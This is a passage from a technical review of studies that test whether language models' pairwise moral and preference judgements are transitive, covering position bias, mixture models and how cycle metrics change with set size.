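Swapping the two vignettes in every pair shouldn't change which one is worse. Each model judged each block in both orders, which makes 30 comparisons. The result of the weak test changed in eight of them, and the result of the mixture test changed in five. Wasson and colleagues report that the ranking, or the list of circular triads, changed in 26. Of the remaining four, two failed in both orders with the same loop, and the other two, both from GPT-5.2, gave the same complete ranking both times.

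These counts treat a swap between two neighbours in the ranking the same as a complete reversal. In 14 of the 30 comparisons, both presentations passed the weak condition, so it is possible to count the pairs whose winner changed:

| Model | Blocks where both presentations passed | Pairs whose winner changed, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 3 |
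| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 18, 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 17, 20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 20 |

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek kept most of their judgements when the options swapped positions. In the other three models' sets, the ranking almost completely reversed. On the second-mildest block, Gemini first ranked a man whipping his pony as the worst of the seven acts and a coach celebrating with the opposing team as the mildest. After the swap, it ranked the coach worst and the man mildest. These four Gemini and Grok blocks each count as two passes, though neither ranking is much evidence of what the model considers wrong.

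The reversals don't perfectly fit the obvious explanation, that these models tend to pick the same position whichever vignette is in it. Llama 4 and Gemini both reversed 20 of the 21 pairs on that same block. If both simply favoured the same position on those pairs, their original rankings could differ only on the two pairs that kept their winner when the vignettes swapped places, one for each model, but they differ on four. If they had favoured opposite positions, the rankings would be almost opposite. The original rankings also look like ordinary moral rankings, with physical care first or second and loyalty last in all five of these blocks.

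An error in matching the swapped answers to the vignettes would produce the same pattern. There is no direct evidence of such an error, and the released probabilities should allow a check. Reversing every arrow in a set doesn't change which triads are circular, so the same number of sets would pass either way. But the error would distort any result that averages the two presentations.

### How averaging can create an order

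Researchers often average a model's answers over different items and prompts before they look for a ranking. To see what this does, Wasson and colleagues averaged the 12 probabilities that each model gave for each pair of principles, one from each block and presentation order. Four of the five models then passed both the weak test and the mixture test. Gemini had failed the mixture test on all 12 of its separate sets. None of the averages met the 0.9 standard.

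Averaging can destroy an order as well as create one. In Wasson and colleagues' example, with the probabilities again for A over B, B over C and A over C, (0.9, 0.6, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.9, 0) each follow an order, but their average, (0.55, 0.75, 0.45), is a cycle. The two sets disagree about A and B and about A and C. The first set's probability is slightly further from 0.5 for A and B, so A narrowly wins that pair in the average. The second set's is slightly further from 0.5 for A and C, so C narrowly wins that pair. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) shows the same effect by averaging Condorcet's three orders, in which every probability is 0 or 1.

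Averaging can also hide cycles. Suppose the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C, and A over C are (0.9, 0.7, 0.4) in one set and (0.4, 0.4, 0.9) in another. Both sets are cycles, running in opposite directions, but their average is (0.65, 0.55, 0.65), which follows the order A, B, C.

Averaging two mixtures of orders, by contrast, always produces another mixture, because averaging the weights on the orders also averages the probabilities they produce. The average can be a mixture even when one of the two sets of probabilities isn't. In Wasson and colleagues' example, (0.2, 0.9, 0) is not a mixture, because 0.2 + 0.9 − 0 = 1.1, which exceeds the triangle inequality's limit of 1. Its average with (0.9, 0.6, 0.9) satisfies all the triangle inequalities, which is enough for three items, so a mixture can produce it even though it contains a cycle.

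Averaging can help a model pass the mixture test, but it can't make the model fail if all its separate sets passed. Contradictory answers often help most because they pull the average towards one half, and probabilities that are all one half fit a mixture easily. A pass on averaged data is therefore poor evidence that the model draws on several moral orders.

Averages can fail the test, as Llama 4's do. The paper lists 11 circular triads for them, which determine the direction of all but two arrows. Unless there are exact ties, at least one more triad must be circular whichever way those two arrows point, so the total is at least 12 out of a possible 14. Coin flips would produce 8.75 on average, and none of Llama 4's separate sets had more than five.

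The four models that passed have similar averaged rankings, with violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the mildest. Wasson and colleagues call this shared hierarchy an artefact of averaging. They claim that the averaged rankings match none of the separate ones, which is correct for three of the four models. The exception is GPT-5.2, whose averaged ranking is identical to its ranking for the fourth block in both presentation orders.

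Another, simpler reason to doubt that the hierarchy reflects principles is that much of it may come from some vignettes being worse examples of wrongdoing than others. People rated some principles' vignettes as worse than others, and the loyalty vignette had the lowest rating in every block. Ranked from highest to lowest average rating across the six blocks, the principles are physical care, sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, and loyalty. The models' averaged rankings agree with this order on 16 to 18 of the 21 pairs.

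### Limits of the study and newer models

Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on people to match vignettes to principles and rate their severity, and never checked whether the models would agree. This affects what the rankings mean but not whether they exist, because whether a set of 21 choices fits an order doesn't depend on what the vignettes represent.

Using a single prompt is a more serious problem for the pass counts. The researchers varied the positions of the vignettes but not the wording of the question. If moral questions are nearly as sensitive to wording as Blumer and colleagues' questions about numbers, rewording the prompt could change the number of passes considerably.

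Letting the models reason before answering might also have made their choices more orderly. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Tak and colleagues found that language models often violated standard axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, but did substantially better when they used more reasoning tokens. Those tests weren't about moral judgement, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning had this effect.

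The researchers queried the models between 26 January and 18 April 2026. No one seems to have published a test of the weak condition on newer models' moral choices. The closest study, by Chawla and colleagues, included two newer open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, but tested the strong condition. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1.000 for economic choices, with OpenAI's frontier models scoring highest. In Wasson and colleagues' study, 98.1 per cent of triads were not circular, which is within that range, though economic options may be easier to rank than vignettes of similar severity.

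Testing reasoning models properly would mean going back to repeated answers, with their sampling error. If a model splits about 60 to 40 on each pair, Toyoda's test would need roughly 105 repeats of each of the 21 questions to confirm an order over seven acts. Testing both presentation orders separately would bring the total to about 4,400 answers for a single block of vignettes, and the model would have to reason before each answer.

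## Testing strong stochastic transitivity on moral choices

A real violation of strong stochastic transitivity, in which p(A,C) is less than the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C), rules out every single-scale model. The condition is therefore worth testing even when a language model's choices contain no cycles. But sampling error distorts this test much more than it distorts a test of weak stochastic transitivity.

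### Why counting violations misleads

Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C and A over C with probability 0.7 each. The strong condition only just holds. A researcher who estimates the three probabilities from repeated answers will see a violation whenever the estimate for A over C is lower than at least one of the others. All three estimates have the same distribution, so if there were no ties, a violation would appear two times in three. Ties lower the rate to about 59 per cent with twenty repeats, and it rises towards 67 per cent as the repeats increase.

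More repeats therefore don't reduce the number of false violations in such a case, but they do make them smaller. The average shortfall drops from about 0.09 with twenty repeats to about 0.02 with 500. False violations of the weak condition, by contrast, are very unlikely with 500 repeats, because all three majorities almost certainly favor the right option.

The problem is smaller when the true probabilities satisfy the condition by a clear margin. In a Bradley–Terry model where A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.7 each, A beats C with probability 0.84. Twenty repeats then give a false violation about one time in six, and more repeats remove these errors.

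Raw counts also depend on how a violation is defined. For one model's judgements of which of two American cities has more people, Chawla and colleagues report an average violation rate of 5.7 per cent in their main text and 42 per cent in an appendix, without explaining the difference. It is safer to measure the size of the shortfalls and compare them with a null distribution, the shortfalls that sampling error alone would produce if the model judged all the options on a single scale.

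### A null distribution from simulated answers

Chawla and colleagues' test works as follows:

1. For each item, average the shares of answers in which it wins against every other item. This is its Borda score, named after an eighteenth-century voting theorist.
2. Take every triple of items in order of Borda score, highest first. If the items are i, j and k, the deficit is the larger of p(i,j) and p(j,k) minus p(i,k), or zero if that is negative. Average the deficits over all triples.
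3. Plot each pair's choice probability against the gap between its two Borda scores, and fit the closest curve that never falls as the gap widens. The curve must equal one half at a gap of zero, but can otherwise have any shape.
4. Use the curve's probabilities to simulate 1,000 datasets, with as many answers per pair as the real one.
5. Calculate the mean deficit of each simulated dataset. The p-value is the share of simulated deficits at least as large as the real one.

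Suppose a model picks A over B in 90 per cent of answers, B over C in 70 per cent and A over C in 70 per cent. The Borda scores are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, and the deficit is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The gap between A and C is wider than the gap between A and B, so the curve can't give A over C a lower probability than A over B. Its closest fit is 0.8 for both pairs and 0.7 for B over C. With 20 answers per pair, about 9 per cent of datasets simulated from these values would have a deficit of 0.2 or more, assuming the items stay in the same order. With 100, fewer than one in a thousand would.

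The mean deficit is not exactly the mean violation of the strong condition, because step 2 doesn't check that the majorities agree with the Borda order. Suppose the model picks B over A 60 per cent of the time, A over C 80 per cent and B over C 90 per cent. These probabilities satisfy the strong condition in the order B, A, C. But if A does well enough against the rest of the set to have a higher Borda score than B, the triple has a deficit of 0.1. If the model's choices followed a single scale, the majorities and the Borda order could disagree only because of sampling error, so such a deficit is still evidence against a single scale.

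### Borda scores as substitutes for hidden scores

In a single-scale model, choice probabilities depend on the gap between the two options' hidden scores. The test uses the gap between their Borda scores instead, which researchers can calculate.

Replacing hidden scores with Borda scores does not reverse the order of any two items if the probabilities are exact and no pair is missing. An item with a higher hidden score does at least as well against every opponent, so its Borda score is also at least as high.

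Borda scores may not preserve the gaps between acts' underlying scores. Suppose 50 acts follow a Bradley–Terry model in which two very serious acts have scores of 10 and 8, 24 acts have a score of 0.5, and the other 24 have a score of 0. The worst act beats the second worst 88 per cent of the time, but their Borda scores differ by only 0.016 because both beat nearly everything else. An act at 0.5 beats an act at 0 only 62 per cent of the time, yet their Borda scores differ by 0.12. No curve that rises with the Borda gap can fit both pairs.

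Chawla and colleagues justify the substitution with an approximation that works best when the items' scores are close together. The scores may be far apart in a set that includes both children and criminals, if the model strongly prefers saving some over others.

The damage from this error is limited, though, because the fitted curve, like any single-scale model, satisfies the strong condition. In both cases the true deficit is zero, and any measured deficit comes from sampling error. A poor fit can only make the estimate of expected sampling error wrong, which matters less as the number of answers grows. Chawla and colleagues don't report the number of answers, which they call M, so it is hard to judge how much the approximation matters in their data.

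They also don't report how often the test would reject a model that really has a single scale. Checking this would be useful because simulation can be unreliable for statistics of this kind. Si tests a related statistic and notes that the standard bootstrap, which resamples the observed data, fails when the true probabilities may lie on the edge of the region that a statistical model allows. Three probabilities of 0.7 lie on such an edge.

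### Fifty characters from the Moral Machine

Each item in the moral task is a type of person, such as an executive or a pregnant woman, sometimes with a crossing signal that shows whether the person is crossing legally. The original experiment had 60 such items in its one-against-one dilemmas, and Chawla and colleagues used 50 of them.

Seven open-weight models received every pair under four prompts and in both presentation orders. The prompts used two wordings, each with and without a role for the model to play. Each of the eight conditions was sampled M times, giving 8M attempted answers per pair. The two people were labelled with randomly chosen letters, so a bias toward the letter A couldn't systematically favour either of them.

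Combining the eight conditions could create violations even if no single condition has any. Suppose the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and A over C are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95 under one prompt, and 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3 under another. Each set satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, the second in the order C, A, B. Their averages are 0.85, 0.55 and about 0.63, which violate it because the probability for A over C is lower than the probability for A over B.

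Chawla and colleagues therefore repeated the test within each combination of prompt and order, fitting a new curve each time. They report the excess, which is the observed mean deficit minus the average simulated one. The excess was positive in every condition for every model, and its median over the eight conditions ranged from 0.0259 for GPT-OSS 20B to 0.0924 for OLMo 3 7B. The main text gives p < 0.01 for these tests, while the appendix gives p ≤ 0.05, with most reaching 0.001.

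GPT-OSS's excess of 0.0259 means that p(i,k) fell short of the larger of the other two probabilities by 2.6 percentage points more than in the simulations, averaged over all 19,600 triples. For OLMo, the excess was 9.2 points. Individual violations can be much larger, since the average includes triples with no shortfall. If a fifth of the triples accounted for all the excess, their average excess would be about 13 points for GPT-OSS and 46 for OLMo.

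The size of the excess is more informative than the p-value. Qwen 3.6 35B's excess for city populations was statistically significant but only 0.0002, which is negligible in practice.

None of these figures is a rate of cycles, since choices can violate the strong condition without forming one.

There is also a problem with testing each presentation order separately. In a given condition, the person with the lower item number always comes first, or always comes second. So a liking for the first position helps a person against some opponents and hurts against others. Suppose A, B and C have Bradley–Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0, and coming first adds 0.8. If C has the lowest number, followed by A and then B, the probabilities are:

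| | Lower number first | Higher number first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| B over C | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| A over C | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The first column violates the strong condition, even though the model has one scale and a simple position bias. Averaging the two orders with equal weight removes the violation because the constant position bonus cancels.

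Some of the reported excess could therefore be position bias. Chawla and colleagues also ran the test on all the answers together, which would largely cancel such a bias, and the test rejected a single scale in nearly all cases. But this combined test mixes the four prompts, and they don't report the size of the excess for it. The cleanest test would use one prompt and average the answers from the two orders. Until someone reports such a test, the claim that no single scale can explain these choices is plausible but not quite established.

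### The mixture Bradley–Terry model

Chawla and colleagues list three explanations from the literature for intransitive choices: comparisons along several dimensions, correlated noise, and the aggregation of several transitive orders. They pursue the third and describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts".

Their mixture Bradley–Terry model has up to five components, each with its own score for every item. To answer a question, the language model first draws a component k with probability π_k. With probability α_k it then flips a coin, and otherwise it follows that component's scores. Within component k,

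p_k(A,B) = α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) × eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

where a and b are the component's scores for A and B. The overall choice probability is the average of these values, weighted by π_k. The coin flip is there because models sometimes say they are picking at random.

The fitting method favours a small number of components. Chawla and colleagues summarise the result as an effective number of components, which is 1 if one component has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally. The human Moral Machine data had three components, with weights of 59, 26 and 15 per cent, and an effective number of 2.57.

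The largest human component favoured children and pregnant women, and the second favoured lawful, high-status people such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had a single component, which resembled the largest human one (rank correlation 0.68). The components of the older Gemma 3 12B were harder to interpret as moral outlooks. One favoured sparing pregnant women but sacrificing children in strollers.

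To check that the extra components weren't just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the hidden probabilities. They did this five times, so every pair was hidden once. With 50 items, the five-component mixture has 254 free parameters and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model has 49, so a better fit to its training data would prove little. In most cases, the mixture matched or beat both the ordinary model and a single component with coin flips on the hidden pairs. The gains were largest for the Moral Machine and for a task about the half-lives of isotopes.

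This is good evidence that a single Bradley–Terry scale misses predictable structure, but weaker evidence that this structure is a set of moral orders. The comparison included neither a model with one order in which some pairs are harder to judge than others, nor a model that scores people along two dimensions. Either might also have predicted the hidden pairs better than the single Bradley–Terry scale did.

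Chawla and colleagues also fitted the components to the pooled answers from all four prompts. If a model's answers follow one order when the prompt assigns it a role and another when it doesn't, two components could appear even though each prompt produces only one order.

The factual tasks are another reason for caution. OLMo had an effective 4.86 components when it compared city populations, which have only one correct order. One of DeepSeek-R1 14B's components ranked Denver third among the 50 cities and another ranked it forty-first. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion" and use the term value pluralism only for the moral and aesthetic tasks. But a model could be confused about a moral question too, and we can't distinguish confusion from pluralism using the fitted components alone.

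### Violations with only one component

If a mixture caused the violations, a model with one fitted component shouldn't have any. With a single component, the probability of choosing one option over another rises with the gap between their scores, even if some choices are coin flips, so the model must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

Gemma 4 31B fails this check. Its effective number of components on the moral task is 1.00, but its median excess is 0.0329, and even its lowest is 0.0235:

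| Model | Median excess | Lowest excess in any condition | Effective components |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0259 | 0.0201 | 3.86 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0329 | 0.0235 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0393 | 0.0131 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.0776 | 0.0719 | 4.89 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.0859 | 0.0792 | 2.85 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.0864 | 0.0792 | 1.93 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.0924 | 0.0739 | 2.43 |

Nor do models with more components have larger excesses. GPT-OSS has the smallest excess and the second-highest number of components. Seven models are too few to measure a relationship, and a mixture of similar orders would produce few violations anyway, but the pattern gives the mixture explanation no support. (The fit for Qwen 2.5 did not converge properly, so its component count is unreliable.)

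Like Gemma 4's fit, seven fits across the other three tasks had an effective number of 1.00 and a positive excess. The largest excess among these seven was 0.0771, for OLMo's comparisons of half-lives.

Position bias might explain part of Gemma 4's result. The excess comes from conditions with a fixed order, while the component count comes from answers that combine both orders, where a constant bias would largely cancel. Some pairs might also be harder for the model to compare than others, or a second component might exist but improve the fit too little for the method to keep it.

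Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate several components from correlated noise. In a single-scale model, the noise in each item's score is independent. Suppose instead that a language model's judgements of two kinds of cruelty to animals rise and fall together from one answer to the next. The shared part cancels when the language model compares them with each other, so that choice is quite consistent. It doesn't cancel when the language model compares either with cheating in an exam, so those choices vary more. The probabilities could then be 0.9 for the choice between the two kinds of cruelty and 0.6 and 0.7 for the choices involving cheating, which would violate the strong condition although each act has one stable average score.

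Correlated noise is also a mixture of orders in the broad sense, since every draw of the noise puts the items in some order. But these orders vary around one ranking rather than reflecting a few rival moral outlooks. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to model the correlations explicitly or find independent evidence for the components of the mixture. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for such evidence in the models' written reasoning or internal activations.

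### Why the vignettes gave a different result

Wasson and colleagues tested for a mixture too, and only 13 of their 60 choice sets fitted one. The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Vignettes | Moral Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Items per set | 7 | 50 |
| Choice probabilities | Read from the first token, without reasoning | Shares of sampled answers, after any reasoning |
| Prompts and orders | One prompt, with each order tested separately | Four prompts and both orders combined for the mixture fit |
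| Mixtures allowed | Any weights on the 5,040 orders | Up to five Bradley–Terry components with coin flips |
| Standard for success | Reproduces all 21 probabilities | Predicts hidden pairs better than one scale |

Different standards for success explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. A mixture can predict hidden choices better than a single scale without reproducing every probability. Combining prompts and orders also favours a mixture, as Wasson and colleagues' averaged probabilities showed. No model appears in both studies, so differences between the models could also contribute to the disagreement.

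The two studies' results agree on single scales, because the 47 vignette sets that don't fit a mixture of orders don't fit a single scale either. Some of these sets may fail only slightly, but the failures can't come from sampling error or from combining the two presentation orders. Anyone with the released probabilities could check the strong condition directly and measure how far each set falls short, without a null distribution.

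### Ladders of outcomes

The Machine Intelligence Normative Theory (MINT) Lab tests coherence by improving one option in small steps. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built 100 ladders from the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used. Each ladder varies one property across seven tiers, from least to most desirable. In one ladder, a person feels happy for ten minutes, and the feeling ranges from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness of that person's life.

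The test compared every tier with the same 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving an alligator from death. Each comparison had twenty trials at a sampling temperature of 0, ten in each presentation order. Each model therefore has 3,000 seven-point curves, one for each combination of ladder and alternative. A curve passes if the model never picks a higher tier less often than the tier below it.

On average across 16 model configurations, 59.5 per cent of curves passed. The highest share was 80.1 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, and the lowest was 10.1 per cent, for the base version of GLM-4.5, which had no training as an assistant. Yet when the models chose directly between two tiers of the same ladder, they picked the higher one about 97 per cent of the time.

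MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, a web summary of the project, describes any fall in the curve as a preference cycle, but a fall creates a cycle only if the probability drops from above one half to below it. Call the fixed alternative X, and suppose a model picks tier 5 over tier 4 with probability 0.97, tier 4 over X with probability 0.7, and tier 5 over X with probability 0.6. These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the last probability to be at least 0.97. They don't form a cycle, because the majorities follow the order tier 5, tier 4, X. If the last probability were 0.4, X would beat tier 5 and there would be a cycle.

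Any true fall breaks the strong condition as long as the model picks the higher tier over the lower one at least half the time, even when X wins both comparisons. If tier 4 beats X with probability 0.4 and tier 5 beats X with probability 0.3, then X beats tier 5 with probability 0.7. The strong condition therefore requires X to beat tier 4 with probability at least 0.7, but the actual probability is 0.6.

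A fall can also be evidence against a mixture of orders. If every order the model draws puts tier 5 above tier 4, then every order with tier 4 above X also has tier 5 above X, so the curve can't fall. More generally, the triangle inequality limits the fall to one minus the probability of picking tier 5 over tier 4. In the example, the limit is 0.03 and the fall is 0.1, so no mixture fits. Even without a cycle, a well-measured fall above the limit would count against both Chawla and colleagues' explanation and a single scale.

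However, it isn't clear how many of the falls are real. If a model's true probabilities for two neighbouring tiers were 0.60 and 0.65, and its twenty answers to each were independent, the estimated curve would fall between them about 31 per cent of the time. Ajayi and colleagues define two checks for sampling error, one based on simulated curves and one on confidence intervals, but report no results from either. They do use a null distribution to test whether the tier helps to predict choices at all, and found that it did for 95 per cent of the combinations of model and ladder. This shows that the models respond to the ladders, but not whether the falls are more than noise.

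At a sampling temperature of 0, a model usually repeats its answer, so twenty trials probably provide closer to two independent answers, one for each order. This reduces sampling error but makes the order of the options matter more. If the model picks tier 4 over X in both orders but tier 5 over X in only one, the win rate against X drops from 1 for tier 4 to about 0.5 for tier 5. This counts as a fall, even though tier 5 and X are tied across the two orders.

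A model can also pass when its choices don't vary with the ladder. If it never picks any tier over X, its curve is flat at zero, which passes. Opus 4.6 with reasoning on had the highest pass rate, but only 58 per cent of its curves had a statistically significant upward trend, so at least 22 per cent of them passed without one. For the GLM-4.5 base model, 87 per cent of curves had a significant upward trend, but only 10 per cent passed. The pass rate alone is therefore a poor way to compare two models' coherence.

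Some of the steps may also be too small or unclear. GPT-5.5 checked 146 ladders and found all six steps clean in only 9. It classified 115 as inconclusive, and these were kept unless they failed another check. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that models may be unable to distinguish some neighbouring tiers.

Turning reasoning on raised the pass rate by 17 to 33 percentage points for the three sizes of GPT-5.4, but lowered it from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent for GLM-4.5 Hybrid. The versions with reasoning also had a different prompt, so the change can't be attributed to reasoning alone. Few of the ladders are about moral wrongs. The largest groups are about American politics (29 ladders) and personal finances (15). A moral version could vary how badly an act hurts its victim and compare each step with a fixed act of disloyalty.

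## How the number of items changes the cycle rate

Wasson and colleagues gave models seven vignettes at a time, Chawla and colleagues used fifty people, and Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes. Researchers summarise cycles with the cycle rate r, the coefficient ζ, the share of choice sets that contain any cycle, or the minimum number of reversals. Most of these figures change with the number of items, even if the model's answers stay the same.

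Take the earlier example of seven acts in a perfect order, except that the model picks the last act over the first. Now draw smaller groups from those seven acts and keep the answers as they are. A group contains a cycle only if it includes both the first act and the last, and reversing that one choice always removes it. The averages over all groups of each size are:

| Items in the group | Cycle rate | ζ | Groups with a cycle | Reversals needed |
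|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 0.86 | 14% | 0.14 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.71 | 29% | 0.29 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.71 | 48% | 0.48 |
| 6 | 14% | 0.64 | 71% | 0.71 |
| 7 | 14% | 0.64 | 100% | 1 |

A researcher would report cycles in one set out of seven using groups of three acts, but in every set using all seven acts. The cycle rate is the only figure that is the same in each row.

### The effect on ζ

The multiplier that converts a cycle rate into ζ depends only on n. Call it f(n), so that ζ = 1 − r·f(n):

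- f(n) = 4(n − 2)/(n + 1) for odd n
- f(n) = 4(n − 1)/(n + 2) for even n

This factor is 1 for three items, 2 for four or five and 2.5 for six or seven. Pokharel and colleagues note that it approaches 4 as the set grows, so ζ approaches 1 − 4r. If 5 per cent of triads are circular, ζ is 0.90 for five items, 0.875 for seven and 0.81 for fifty, and it approaches 0.80 as the set grows further.

ζ falls because it compares the count with a maximum that becomes a smaller share of all triads. With three items, the only triad can be circular. In a very large set, at most about a quarter of the triads can be. A cycle rate of 5 per cent is therefore a twentieth of the maximum in the smallest set and a fifth of it in a very large one.

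As printed, Pokharel and colleagues' definition of r is the number of circular triads divided by the number of pairs. This must be a misprint, since their text describes r as a share of triads and their later formulas treat it as one. Dividing by pairs would give an average r of 4 if each choice among fifty items were made by coin flip, and a share can't exceed 1.

*JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) provides a large complete set of comparisons for checking the formula. JEV, a commercial classifier, compared 80 items in a political text task, and 639 of the 82,160 triads were circular. The cycle rate is 0.78 per cent and f(80) is 3.85, so ζ is 0.970. A seven-item set with the same cycle rate would have a ζ of 0.981. The difference is small because cycles are rare in this set. At a cycle rate of 20 per cent, ζ would be 0.50 for seven items and 0.23 for eighty.

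### Sets with at least one cycle

The share of sets with any cycle depends much more on n. If triads were independent, it would be

1 − (1 − r)^(number of triads)

With r at 2 per cent, this gives 8 per cent for sets of four items and 51 per cent for sets of seven.

Triads aren't independent, because they share pairs. In a nearly perfect order, one contrary choice between distant items makes several triads circular. Circular triads therefore tend to occur in bunches, and more sets have none than if triads were independent.

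It is possible to calculate the size of this effect for a simple case, in which the model has a true order and departs from it with the same probability on every pair. As Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, note, a model that follows its order with probability p has an expected cycle rate of p(1 − p), whatever the number of items. An error probability of 2.04 per cent makes this rate 2 per cent:

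| Items | Triads | Sets with a cycle if triads were independent | Sets with a cycle under equal error probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8% | 6% |
| 5 | 10 | 18% | 12% |
| 7 | 35 | 51% | 26% |
| 10 | 120 | 91% | 52% |
| 20 | 1,140 | nearly 100% | 97% |

For seven items, the independence formula predicts about twice as many sets with cycles as this model produces. The formula also fails for coin flips, where it predicts that 0.004 per cent of seven-item sets will have no cycle, but the true figure is 0.24 per cent.

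Real judgements show the same bias. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) had four language models compare eight summaries of each of 30 articles on four criteria, including coherence and fluency. For each combination of model and criterion, between 0.8 and 4.1 per cent of triads were circular, and between 33 and 67 per cent of articles had at least one circular triad. The independence formula predicts too many articles with cycles in all 16 combinations. It comes closest for Llama 3.1 70B on coherence, predicting 36 per cent when the true figure is 33. For Mistral Small on coherence, it predicts 90 per cent when the true figure is 50. One article had 17 of the roughly 69 circular triads in that combination.

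Some studies include the set size in their definition of inconsistency. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines a "non-transitivity ratio" as the share of groups of k responses that contain any violation, and reports it for k = 4 and k = 5. Violations include inconsistent ties as well as loops. For a fixed pool of responses, the ratio for groups of five can never be lower than the ratio for groups of four, because any violation in a group of four is also in every group of five that includes it. A study that reported the ratio for groups of five would therefore look worse than one that reported it for groups of four, even if the judges were equally consistent.

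### Minimum reversals

The minimum number of reversals also grows as items are added, but more slowly than the number of triads. If a model departs from its order on 2 per cent of pairs, the minimum averages at most about 0.4 for seven items and about 25 for fifty.

Dividing by the number of pairs removes most, but not all, of this growth. A contrary choice between two neighbours in the ranking usually creates no cycle, so it doesn't need reversing, and neighbours make up 29 per cent of the pairs among seven items but only 4 per cent among fifty. The share of choices that need reversing is therefore somewhat below the error probability in a small set and approaches it as the set grows. If two studies differ in this share only because their sets differ in size, the difference is not evidence that one model makes more errors than the other.

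### When new items change the cycle rate itself

So far the cycle rate has been constant. Whether it stays constant when a researcher adds items depends on which items they add.

In a Bradley–Terry model, a researcher can extend the scale by adding acts that are worse than the worst or milder than the mildest, each separated from its neighbour by the same gap in score, β. The cycle rate then falls roughly as 1/n², as Pokharel and colleagues prove:

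1. The model picks the milder of two acts that are d places apart with probability 1/(1 + e^(βd)), which is less than e^(−βd).
2. Take three acts, with a places between the first and second and b places between the second and third. They form a loop only if the model gets the first and third acts the wrong way round, or gets both closer pairs the wrong way round. Each of these has a probability below e^(−β(a+b)), so the chance of a loop is below 2e^(−β(a+b)).
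3. Fewer than n triads have any particular values of a and b. The chances in step 2 shrink so fast that they add up to a finite total over all values of a and b. The expected number of loops is therefore at most n times a constant.
4. The number of loops can't grow more slowly than n either, because any three successive acts have the same chance of forming one, and there are n − 2 such triads.
5. The total number of triads grows as n³, so the share that are circular falls as 1/n².

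The reason is that most of the new triads contain acts far apart in score, and the model almost never gets these wrong. With a gap of one unit, the expected cycle rate is 4.2 per cent for seven acts, 1.4 per cent for thirteen and 0.1 per cent for fifty. (These are all sampled cycles, since a Bradley–Terry model has no probabilistic ones.)

The other figures then seem to conflict. As the number of acts increases from seven to fifty, ζ rises from 0.90 to 0.996, which looks like a large improvement in consistency, but the expected number of circular triads also rises, from 1.5 to 19. The share of sets with a cycle rises to at least 89 per cent, because fifty acts contain sixteen separate groups of three neighbours, each with a 12.7 per cent chance of forming a loop.

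If the researcher instead fits more evenly spaced acts into a fixed range, the cycle rate rises. Seven acts one unit apart cover six units and have an expected cycle rate of 1.4 per cent. Thirteen acts spread evenly over the same six units are half a unit apart, and their expected rate is 6.0 per cent. The rate approaches about 8 per cent as the researcher adds more acts. It rises because seven evenly spaced acts include no very close pairs. Acts drawn at random from the range would average about 8 per cent at any set size, since some would land close together.

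Chatterjee and Bhattacharya show more generally that if every item is a random draw from one fixed population, the expected cycle rate is the same for every n. Their theory covers Bradley–Terry models and models with cyclic preferences, such as one with three groups of items that beat each other like rock, paper and scissors.

Pokharel and colleagues say that their equally spaced model has a precedent in the simulations of Negahban, Oh and Shah, who developed the Rank Centrality ranking method. The two models are identical for any one set size, but they behave quite differently as the set grows, because the gap between neighbours in those simulations is a constant divided by n. If that constant stays the same, adding items packs them into a nearly fixed range, and the cycle rate doesn't fall as 1/n².

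Moral vignettes are probably closer to the packed case. Wasson and colleagues' six blocks contain 42 vignettes, with human ratings from 1.6 to 3.7 on the five-point wrongness scale. Merging the blocks would multiply the number of items by six, but the range of ratings would be only 1.5 to 2.3 times that of a single block. If the ratings roughly match the models' own scales, the cycle rate might fall somewhat, but by far less than the 36-fold drop implied by the 1/n² rule. Adding murders and white lies would extend the range much further and make the models look more consistent, but we would learn nothing new about how they handle the difficult comparisons.

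### Housing and emergency triage

Pokharel and colleagues studied how ζ changes with n in two tasks where a ranking could decide who gets help. In the first, a model read two households' answers to a homelessness questionnaire and judged which was more vulnerable, meaning more likely to need homeless services again within two years. The St. Louis records covered 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. In the second, the model decided which of two emergency patients should be seen first, using details such as vital signs, symptoms and medication. The 500 patients came from a Boston hospital's records.

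The three models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. All are small and date from 2024 or early 2025. They ran at a sampling temperature of 0.1, which makes them give their more likely answer more often than they would at a temperature of 1.

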